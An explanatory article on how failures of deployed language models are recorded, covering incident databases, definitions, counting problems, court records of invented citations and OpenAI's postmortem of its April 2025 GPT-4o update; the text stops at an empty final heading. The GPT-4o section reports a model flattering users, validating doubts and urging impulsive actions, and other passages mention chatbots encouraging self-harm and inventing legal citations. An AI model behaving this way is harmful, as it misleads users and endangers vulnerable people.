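# Public Records of Failures in Deployed Language Models

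## What a failure record is and why language models make one hard to keep

A failure record is a written account of something that went wrong with a product or service, which lets people who were not there learn what happened. Aviation and medicine have long relied on such records. Language models, which are much newer, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. Most people encounter them through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

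Records of language model failures can help prevent repeats of past harm, find new risks, check whether safety measures work and price insurance, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). All of these uses depend on knowing which system failed and what state it was in at the time, and this is often the hardest thing to establish for a language model product.

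### The layers of the product

A chatbot is several pieces of software working together. If a woman asks a chatbot when her tax return is due and it gives her a date a month too late, the mistake could have started in any of five places.

The core of a deployed system is the trained model, a huge set of numbers that turns the conversation so far into the next piece of text. If most of its training text gave an old deadline, the model may well produce that deadline. The vendor also puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's words. An instruction to keep answers short could make the model leave out the warning that deadlines differ between countries. Vendors also run filters. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic classifiers that screen what users type and what the model produces, with slower checks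 on stored conversations afterwards. A badly tuned filter might block a correct answer and leave the user with a vague one.

Serving software stores the conversation, passes it to the model and returns the reply. If it drops an earlier message in which the woman said where she lives, the model may answer for the wrong country. The app also has settings that control such things as whether the model searches the web and how long it reasons before answering. With search off, the model has only the dates it learned in training. The woman can't tell these cases apart, because in each she sees only a wrong or unhelpful answer.

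Three faults of this kind affected Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, within seven weeks in spring 2026. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A change on March 26 was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions that had been idle, but a bug kept clearing it at every turn. Anthropic later explained that on April 16 it added a system prompt instruction to make the model less wordy, which made its code worse. Users had complained for weeks that Claude had got worse, and they were right about the product, but the faults were in the settings, code and instructions around the model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also concluded that the models themselves were not to blame.

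The vendor of a web chatbot can change every one of these layers on its own servers, and users get the change without installing an update. They may see only a product name that stays the same from month to month. Claude Code is a partial exception because programmers install part of it on their own computers, so The Decoder could tie the end of the trouble to a numbered release.

Failures in older software were easier to demonstrate later, because a customer who still had last year's disc could reinstall it and reproduce the fault. With a deployed language model, nobody outside the company can run last month's system prompt unless someone saved a copy. Repeating the question doesn't settle much either, because models vary their answers between attempts. A correct answer on the second try may be luck, or it may mean that the vendor has repaired something. A repair that the vendor doesn't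 disclose is called a silent patch.

### Who writes failures down

Existing records differ considerably in who writes them and why, and two terms help tell them apart. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of a system that allows unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm. The chatbot's tendency to give the wrong tax deadline is a flaw even before anyone asks about taxes. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance by hiding text in a web page that makes a chatbot reveal private data.

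Vulnerabilities have the most settled system of records. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each one a public number, called a CVE, so that everyone in the software industry can refer to it in the same way. There is no equivalent system for ordinary wrong answers, where no attacker is involved.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can read it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
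| Independent database | People outside the vendor, sometimes with automated tools, from public sources | Anyone | A public report of harm or possible harm |
| Changelog (dated list of changes) | The vendor | Usually anyone | A change that the vendor chooses to list |
| Status page (live notice of service problems) | The vendor | Usually anyone | An outage or a rise in failed requests |
| Postmortem (account of a failure, its causes and its repair) | The vendor | Anyone, if the vendor publishes it | A failure that the vendor decides to explain |
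| CVE | An organisation with authority to assign numbers, sometimes the vendor itself | Anyone | A report of a security vulnerability |
| Court file | The parties and the court | Mostly anyone, apart from sealed papers | A lawsuit or prosecution |
| Report to a regulator | The vendor, or sometimes a business that uses the system | The authority, which often has no duty to publish | An event that meets a legal definition |

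The vendor writes most of these records, and for changelogs and postmortems it usually also decides whether there is anything to report. Independent databases still depend partly on the vendor. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, advise editors to base an entry, where possible, on a primary public document such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company disclosure. Editors can also use news reports and even social media posts, but someone must first have noticed the failure and written about it publicly.

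Reports to regulators may never reach the public. Neither the European Union's reporting rules nor the state laws in California and New York require authorities to publish the reports they receive (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

A gradual decline in answer quality is especially likely to go unrecorded. A status page mainly shows whether the service responds, and a chatbot that gives poor answers still responds. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out "degraded performance" unless there is evidence of meaningful downstream effects. The rule is reasonable for a database of harm, which would otherwise fill up with complaints about slow or mediocre software. But it means a case like Claude Code's will often leave no official record beyond what the vendor publishes.

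### Two definitions of an incident

Whether an event enters a database also depends on how its keepers define "incident". Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions were still inconsistent a year later. Much of the disagreement is about near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Reporting duties in the EU and California use narrower terms, "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in California.

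The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors count an event as an incident if an AI system allegedly played a part in harm, or "near harm", to people, property or the environment. They record what public sources allege and do not rule on whether each claim is true. For an event to count as near harm, the AI system must have helped to create a chain of events that could readily have done damage, and something independent of the system must have stopped it. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot meets this definition, but a robot detecting the problem and shutting itself down usually doesn't. The editors classify potential harm that has not yet occurred, or that nobody has detected, separately as an "issue".

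The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health
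- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Events that could plausibly lead to such harm are "hazards", and near misses belong there.

The tax question shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose the woman had already filed her return and asked only out of curiosity. Nobody relied on the answer, so the AI Incident Database would normally treat it as an issue or a plain product error. Under the OECD's wording it is at most a hazard, because the same answer could cost the next person money. If she instead plans around the wrong date, misses the real one and pays a fine, the OECD's definition makes it an incident, because Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property. It is also an incident under the database's definition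 if the editors consider the fine more than an ordinary inconvenience.

A case between these is harder to classify. She plans around the wrong date, but her accountant happens to call in time and she files the return that evening. The AI Incident Database can count this as an incident because an outsider prevented the harm, while the OECD counts it as a hazard. The two collections can therefore report different incident totals even though they cover much the same material.

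Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database would align its "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". The October 2026 guide still uses "issue". Aligning the two terms would not settle the accountant's case, because the database counts near harm as an incident.

### What a useful record contains

To learn from a failure, others need enough detail to judge whether the same thing could happen to them. A record first needs three dates: when the failure began, when somebody detected it and when the vendor fixed it. The time from start to detection shows how long the vendor's checks missed the problem, and the time from detection to repair shows how quickly the vendor acted. Other users can also use the dates to check whether they asked about their taxes before the problem was fixed.

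It also helps to know who noticed a failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Existing reporting forms differ in which dates they include. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 items for the OECD, seven of them mandatory. The date of first known occurrence is optional, and there is no separate field for the date of detection or repair. The European Commission's template has fields for start, end and detection dates, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it leaves "end date" undefined, so one company might enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

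A record also needs the exact version, which for a language model product includes the system prompt and settings as well as the model. Anthropic's instruction about wordiness was live for only four days, so knowing the model's name and the month would not be enough to tell whether it had affected a given user. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that Anthropic has since promised to version its system prompt changes more carefully. In the OECD framework, the name and version of the system are again optional.

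The record should also give the cause, including which layer failed and why testing missed it. The OECD form offers categories such as "human error" and "contributing factor", with room to elaborate, but a ticked box alone would give another company little to act on. The record should say who and how many people were affected, and what the vendor changed. The vendor's changes are easy to leave out, and "Action(s) taken" is another optional field on the OECD form. A vendor might correct the wrong tax date by retraining the model, or it might add a filter that blocks questions about deadlines. With only a filter, the model would still contain the wrong date and might produce it when someone phrased the question differently.

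There is a decent argument for keeping so much optional. Perset and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to file a report, and the woman with the late tax return cannot know which system prompt was live that day. The vendor is more likely to know, and the OECD framework lets countries require more from those with privileged access. Mandatory reporting would still leave gaps, though, because logs can be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed, as Paeth and colleagues warn. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, which seems better than forcing a guess or leaving an ambiguous blank.

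### The counting problem

The example so far has involved one woman, but a popular chatbot might give the same wrong deadline to thousands of people in a week. It isn't obvious whether that counts as one incident or thousands. Paeth and colleagues call this "multiplicity", and Sidhu and colleagues list it among the field's open problems.

The AI Incident Database calls a repeat a "variant", meaning a separate event with the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. Editors can also record a bounded series of events as one incident, and they choose whichever treatment they judge more useful. The OECD definition allows for a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. They give no threshold, though a thousand modest fines might qualify.

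The number of failures in a record can depend on when the press covers them. The OECD's monitor collects press articles and uses language models to group those about the same event. It adds articles to an event for up to four days, and according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, later articles are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit filed a month after a failure could therefore add a second event for the same failure.

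Counting database entries can give a very different total from estimating the instances of harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with US users who sought support. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented two instances of harm and the 2025 entries between about 10,000 and 110,000. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described broad patterns rather than single events.

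They then used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to make a separate estimate of roughly 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. This estimate is rough because it assumes other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and it counts bad responses rather than injuries.

By the same estimate, the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. If that is right, the share that went badly fell by more than two-fifths, even though the number that went badly rose. A count of incidents alone would have hidden the improvement, and 12 database entries would not have shown the scale.

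A repair team would count the thousands of wrong tax dates as one failure, because they have one cause and need one fix, but the people who paid fines suffered thousands of separate losses. A record can capture both with a single entry for the cause and a field for the number of people affected. The OECD form has such a field, which is also optional, but for a chatbot the number usually has to come from the vendor's logs.

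## The AI Incident Database and other collections built from public sources

In late 2018, Sean McGregor started the project that became the AI Incident Database. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that aviation and nuclear power had long recorded their failures, but AI had no shared record and companies were repeating one another's mistakes. He built the database with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, and it opened to the public in November 2020.

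The comparison with aviation is limited because the database's editors can't investigate incidents the way air crash investigators do, by examining the wreckage and questioning the crew. They depend on what is already public, mostly news articles.

### From a news story to an incident number

According to Mengesha and colleagues, most submissions to the AI Incident Database seem to come from people who happen to read a news article about an incident, although some contributors set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to follow the foreign press. Anyone can submit a report, but 123 named people sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions received by mid-2026.

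An editor then reads the article and decides whether the event fits the database's definition of an incident. A new event gets a title and a number, an idea borrowed from the CVE programme. Incident 8, for example, concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. If a second newspaper covers the tax fines, the editor links its article to the existing number. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 linked reports, an average of between four and five reports per incident (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026).

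The last step is classification, in which people or programs attach standard labels to the incident so that others can search for it and compare it with others. The editors call each set of labels a taxonomy. One taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harm, such as the fines, from intangible harm, which observers usually can't see directly and may judge differently across cultures.

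The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy describes what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the harm. Annotators mark each label as known or potential. For the tax story, they would know that the system's goal was to answer questions, but they could list outdated training data only as a potential cause. When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, annotators had applied the CSET labels to 214 of more than 750 incidents and the failure labels to 188.

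### What the editors learned

Paeth and colleagues also described the cases the editors found hardest. Some had no clear dates. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and it is unclear when its faulty parts came into use. The harm had no obvious end either, since many children went into foster care. A chatbot that slowly gets worse would be just as hard to date.

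Other cases have no clear victim. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to name one viewer who was harmed, though the effect on public debate might be serious. The editors include such cases but admit that they are the hardest to compare with other incidents.

Causation is a deeper problem because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Saying that the chatbot caused a fine implies that the person would have filed on time without it. Paeth and colleagues think that editors should record this uncertainty and carry on, as aviation investigators do. But the database's core entries don't record it explicitly, and only the failure taxonomy has labels for it.

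Trained annotators also disagreed with one another. The CSET team revised its definitions and examples several times, which reduced the disagreement but did not end it. The failure taxonomy covers only technical faults, so it could not be applied to a large class of incidents in which the software worked as its developers intended, such as when a fraudster makes a convincing fake video of a politician.

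### The OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of human editors. It groups press articles about the same event, then uses language models to classify each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. This lets the OECD cover many languages in close to real time. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

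The sixfold difference in size may overstate how many more events the OECD has found. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for self-harm cases involving chatbots. The monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the trend. The 12 matches in the AI Incident Database included six individual cases. The smaller collection therefore had more distinct events, although this was a single search and the two counts used slightly different criteria. The AI Incident Database is also easier to check, because anyone can download all of it, while the OECD's site limits downloads to 100 results at a time.

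A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, has more than 2,000 cases. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes it as focusing most, of the three, on social effects and accountability. Each entry names the developer and the organisation using the system, summarises what happened, and lists the harms, consequences and responses, but gives little technical detail. The field for responses is useful because other sources often don't record what the vendor changed.

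All three collections depend on the press. Mengesha and colleagues think the first two probably use many of the same articles, so an event that appears in both may not have two independent confirmations.

### Growth, and the share that concerns language models

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. These totals are provisional because editors keep adding incidents to earlier years. The OECD's monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

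Much of this growth comes from generated video, voices and images rather than from chatbots giving bad answers. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort every entry in the AI Incident Database. Systems that generate such media now account for around half of reported incidents, and the number of these incidents has risen steeply since 2022. Across the whole dataset, MIT finds that deepfake video is the largest category by purpose and that about half of incidents were intentional. Abraham and colleagues counted 296 deepfake incidents up to September 2025, roughly a quarter of the archive at that time.

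MIT's summaries don't give a separate share for language models. Language models account for at most about half of recent entries, and probably much less, because that half also includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and recommendation systems. Language models are also hard to separate from other systems because many chatbots now make pictures.

The share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to a wrong tax deadline, fell between 2021 and 2025. Such failures may not have become rarer, because fraud and scams grew as a share over the same years and are easier to turn into a news story. The database increasingly records what people do with AI on purpose, which makes it less useful for learning how a product broke.

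### Testing the automated classifier

The accuracy of the MIT figures depends on the language model that assigns the labels. Mylius (2025) describes the process in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The model first summarises the reports on an incident, identifies the harms and assigns the risk categories. In a second step, it rates the severity of each harm from the structured list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

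MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal pilot, which compared eight language models with two reviewers who had backgrounds in AI research. MIT chose ten incidents, one from each of seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers worked separately, read only the raw reports and followed the same instructions as the models. They classified each incident by severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, risk domain and narrower subdomain. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on consensus labels, which MIT used to score the models.

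Severity and legal risk level are ordered scales, so MIT measured agreement on them with quadratic weighted kappa. It equals 1 when two reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as much as chance would produce, and less than 0 when they agree less than that. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. If one reviewer rates a harm 1, a rating of 3 from the other is penalized four times as much as a rating of 2.

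The two humans agreed with a kappa of only 0.31 on severity ("fair" on the usual scale) and 0.56 on EU risk level ("moderate"). Several models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, cause and domain with no change to their instructions. The models that fell short on subdomain did so by about one incident. The models did much worse on EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero.

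MIT then asked one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to read the explanations behind the mistaken ratings and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on 94% of repeated runs on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5.

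This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. With ten incidents, changing one label moves the score by ten percentage points on three of the five classifications. MIT also used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to calculate the final score, so the gain may not carry over to other incidents. For this reason, it plans a larger study with some incidents held back.

MIT also used different standards for the models and the human reviewers. It compared the models with a consensus that the reviewers reached after discussion, but compared the reviewers with each other before they had talked. A model can therefore "match humans" by agreeing with the consensus about as well as two people agree on a first reading. It would help to know how close each reviewer's first ratings came to the consensus. On severity, matching humans is a low standard because agreement between two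 informed people was only 0.31. A chart of "severe" incidents over time therefore deserves much less trust than a chart of how many involved fraud.

### What news reports leave out

Even a perfect classifier could only sort the incidents that reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an event must pass through to be included. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses compound across the stages, so if half of the events got through each one (a made-up figure), only one in 64 would be included.

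The events that get through are a biased sample. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user is much more likely to be included than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. In a business survey in Stanford HAI's report, 8% of organisations said they had experienced AI incidents in 2025, and half of those had between three and five. The survey doesn't show how many of these incidents became public, but it seems unlikely that many did.

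Abraham and colleagues checked news-based data against an official count, which is rarely possible. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles they drive each year. The researchers compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly numbers was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no match. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199.

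They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once from the news data and once from the official data. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062). The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the database because the two sources cover different events. The state counts even a scraped bumper, which would rarely make the news, and the news data also included Tesla incidents and events outside California. The low agreement shows that the database's monthly counts are a poor guide to how often self-driving cars collide, even though journalists watch the technology closely. It doesn't show that the database misses serious crashes.

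The official mileage also made it possible to calculate incidents per million miles. This rate appeared to fall from late 2020 to late 2024, because the cars were driving more while incident counts in the database stayed flat, but the fall was not statistically significant. There is no public equivalent of the mileage for language models. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

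McGregor, the database's founder, co-wrote both the public health paper and Mengesha and colleagues' study, which warn against reading its counts as rates. That mistake is easy to make. In early 2026 a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

News-based entries also contain little information about causes. Several crashes of the same car model may come from different faults, but Paeth and colleagues note that the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. Outsiders writing about a chatbot usually find it even harder to identify the cause of a failure. The press could explain what had gone wrong with Claude Code only because Anthropic published an account of it.

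Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 news articles from the three databases and used a language model to extract any action taken in response. It found at least one in about 6,900 articles, or 71%. That figure covers more than repairs, because the researchers used a broad definition of mitigation that included lawsuits, fines, apologies and training courses. They also added a new category, "Avoidance & Denial", for companies that rejected responsibility or said they had followed the rules. In one article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the extracted actions included an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and the use of machine learning to find harmful content, with no indication of whether any of it worked.

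Some incidents take much longer than others to enter the public record. The average delay between event and report was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise an average more than a median. But a deepfake is public as soon as someone posts it, while a product failure often isn't public when it happens.

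### A database built from court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, avoids some of these problems by using an official source. Since lawyers began using chatbots, judges have repeatedly found citations to cases that don't exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough for inclusion, but he makes exceptions for some decisions in which a judge discussed AI use without confirming it.

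His best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023. Lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six invented decisions in a filing. When the court challenged the citations, they submitted supposed copies of the opinions, also produced by ChatGPT. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The entry gives the court, the date, the type of user, the tool, the number and kind of inventions, the penalty and the judge's reasoning. Few news-based entries contain as much, and a reader can check this one against the ruling.

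The collection held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). A single kind of mistake in a single setting had produced more entries than the AI Incident Database held for all of AI a few months earlier. Courts write a decision each time, while newspapers soon lose interest in reporting more fake citations.

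The growth in cases doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed. Some of the growth may also come from judges getting better at spotting them. To get a rate, researchers have to test the tools. Varun Magesh and colleagues did this in a 2025 article, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and found that AI legal research tools that look up sources before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. That range applies to those products as they were then.

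Charlotin's count also depends on his rule for inclusion. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom that includes both suspected and confirmed cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that this list reached 100 in October 2026. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database recorded a professional sanction, and that people representing themselves made up the largest US group, with 885 entries.

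For anyone interested in the products, the biggest gap is the name of the tool. Of those 587 entries, 321 describe the tool as "implied" and 145 as "unidentified", so about four in five don't show which product generated the false citation, let alone which version. The court has no need to identify the product or find out why it failed, because the lawyer had a duty to check the citation whatever software produced it.

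The database is mostly informative for lawyers. A US federal appeals court cited it in February 2026, and Pfefferkorn used it in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* to examine which lawyers get caught. An AI company could learn from it that its product invents case law, but the company presumably knows that already, and it could not learn much about whether last month's update made the problem better or worse.

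### Fear of lawsuits and the case for starting with security

The companies could fill many of these gaps. McGregor had hoped that they and governments would build their own databases and share the contents, but in June 2026 he wrote that this had not happened. He blames liability law. To record an AI incident, a company has to write down that its product harmed someone, which is also something an injured person must prove to win damages. In a US lawsuit the other side can demand internal documents, so a frank account of what went wrong and why could become evidence against the company that wrote it.

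McGregor thinks the danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar suits are pending. OpenAI also faces a growing number of product liability suits. He suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

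The incentive he describes is plausible, but he doesn't name a company whose lawyers stopped it from contributing. If he is right, companies should be more open about failures that injured nobody. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults fits his theory, since worse code is seldom a basis for an injury claim. The "Avoidance & Denial" responses fit too, because Popchanovska and colleagues interpret them as attempts to limit liability. Neither is strong evidence, because a company might also keep quiet to protect its reputation, to save staff time, or because nobody has asked it to disclose its failures.

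California's self-driving rules suggest that fear of lawsuits need not stop companies from reporting failures. Collisions can lead to legal claims, but companies report them anyway because the state penalises those that don't. Airlines also face enormous claims after a crash. McGregor himself credits aviation's success to a culture in which people can report a failure without expecting punishment, and legal protections support that culture. Liability probably deters voluntary reports, but it is less clear that it would stop companies from reporting when the law requires it.

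His advice to companies also has drawbacks. US law generally protects what a client tells its lawyer, but not the underlying facts, so complaints and bug reports may still come out in court. And if the arrangement works as intended, only the company's engineers learn from the failure. That is better than having no record, but it falls far short of the shared memory that McGregor set out to build.

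He recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and label them clearly as such. The CVE programme and the practices around it already exist, and most people accept that sharing information about vulnerabilities helps everyone. A public list of harms caused by powerful companies' products would meet much more resistance. He gives the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose authority to publish data on dangerous products is still contested. Once a government has the staff and systems to handle security reports, he argues, it can consider adding other kinds of incidents.

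This seems politically sensible, and attacks on AI systems are a serious problem in their own right. The second step is less certain to follow. McGregor and his co-author Kathrin Grosse have themselves warned that security methods fit other incidents badly, so a government might have to build much of the wider system from scratch.

A security-first system would also miss most incidents in the existing databases. The largest group in MIT's classification involves malicious people, but the great majority of those cases are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, where the criminal uses an AI tool and doesn't need to break into one. The system would miss ordinary product failures too, such as the wrong tax deadlines and the decline of Claude Code.

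## OpenAI's account of the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew it within days and then published a long postmortem that described how it had trained the faulty version and why its own checks had let it through. News-based databases rarely have either kind of information.

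### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and completed it the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI wrote that it had improved how the model solved problems in science and mathematics and when it saved memories, and had made "subtle changes to the way it responds". It didn't mention there that it had changed how it used people's ratings in training. Neowin (2025) reported that the company shared no new test scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

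Many users complained on social media over the weekend. Willison's favourite example in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) was a Reddit user's joke pitch for a business selling excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT called "genius". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance.

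By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality too sycophantic and annoying. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was online by April 30. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison called the post "relatively thin". He much preferred the postmortem OpenAI published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

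The release notes list the reversal under April 29, but that entry links to the postmortem of May 2. OpenAI must therefore have edited the entry on May 2 or later, and nothing in it marks the edit. The change helped readers, but it shows that a changelog entry can contain text the vendor wrote after the entry's date.

### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One signal might reward correct answers, another safe answers, and another answers that users like. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

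A made-up example shows why the weights matter. Someone asks whether to put their savings into a bad business idea, and the model produces a candid answer and a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering answer 5. A signal based on user ratings scores them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, and the model learns to flatter, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

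The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but in its "early assessment" OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the shift larger, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

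The two statements don't quite match on the ratings. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of how it normally teaches its models. In the second, it listed a signal based on that data among the things the update had introduced. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, took this to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings this way before, which surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting them for years. Perhaps it had used them earlier in a weaker form. Other developers would want to know whether the ratings did no harm for years at a low weight or caused trouble as soon as OpenAI trained on them, because the lesson would be different.

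### Why the checks did not stop it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through four main kinds of check. It also tested its most advanced models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to prepared sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
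| Expert spot checks | The impressions of experienced staff who spent time talking to the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI published no result |
| Small user trial (A/B test) | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | These users seemed to like the model |

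None of the offline evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, also explicitly discourages flattery. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the approval process.

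The user trial was badly suited to catching the flattery. OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just used the new reward signal to train the model to earn better ratings, so a flattering model ought to do well. OpenAI admits that the trial lacked the right signals but doesn't point out that the training and the trial relied on the same kind of data.

The expert testers had not explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to release the update, which had good test results, despite vague misgivings among some of its staff. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

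OpenAI also had no rule requiring anyone to resolve concerns about the model's personality, including the testers' doubts, before release. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to stop a launch.

The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Testers presumably have vague doubts about some updates that turn out fine, but OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens. Without that figure, another company can't tell whether such doubts should stop a release or only prompt another week of testing.

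### The postmortem as a record

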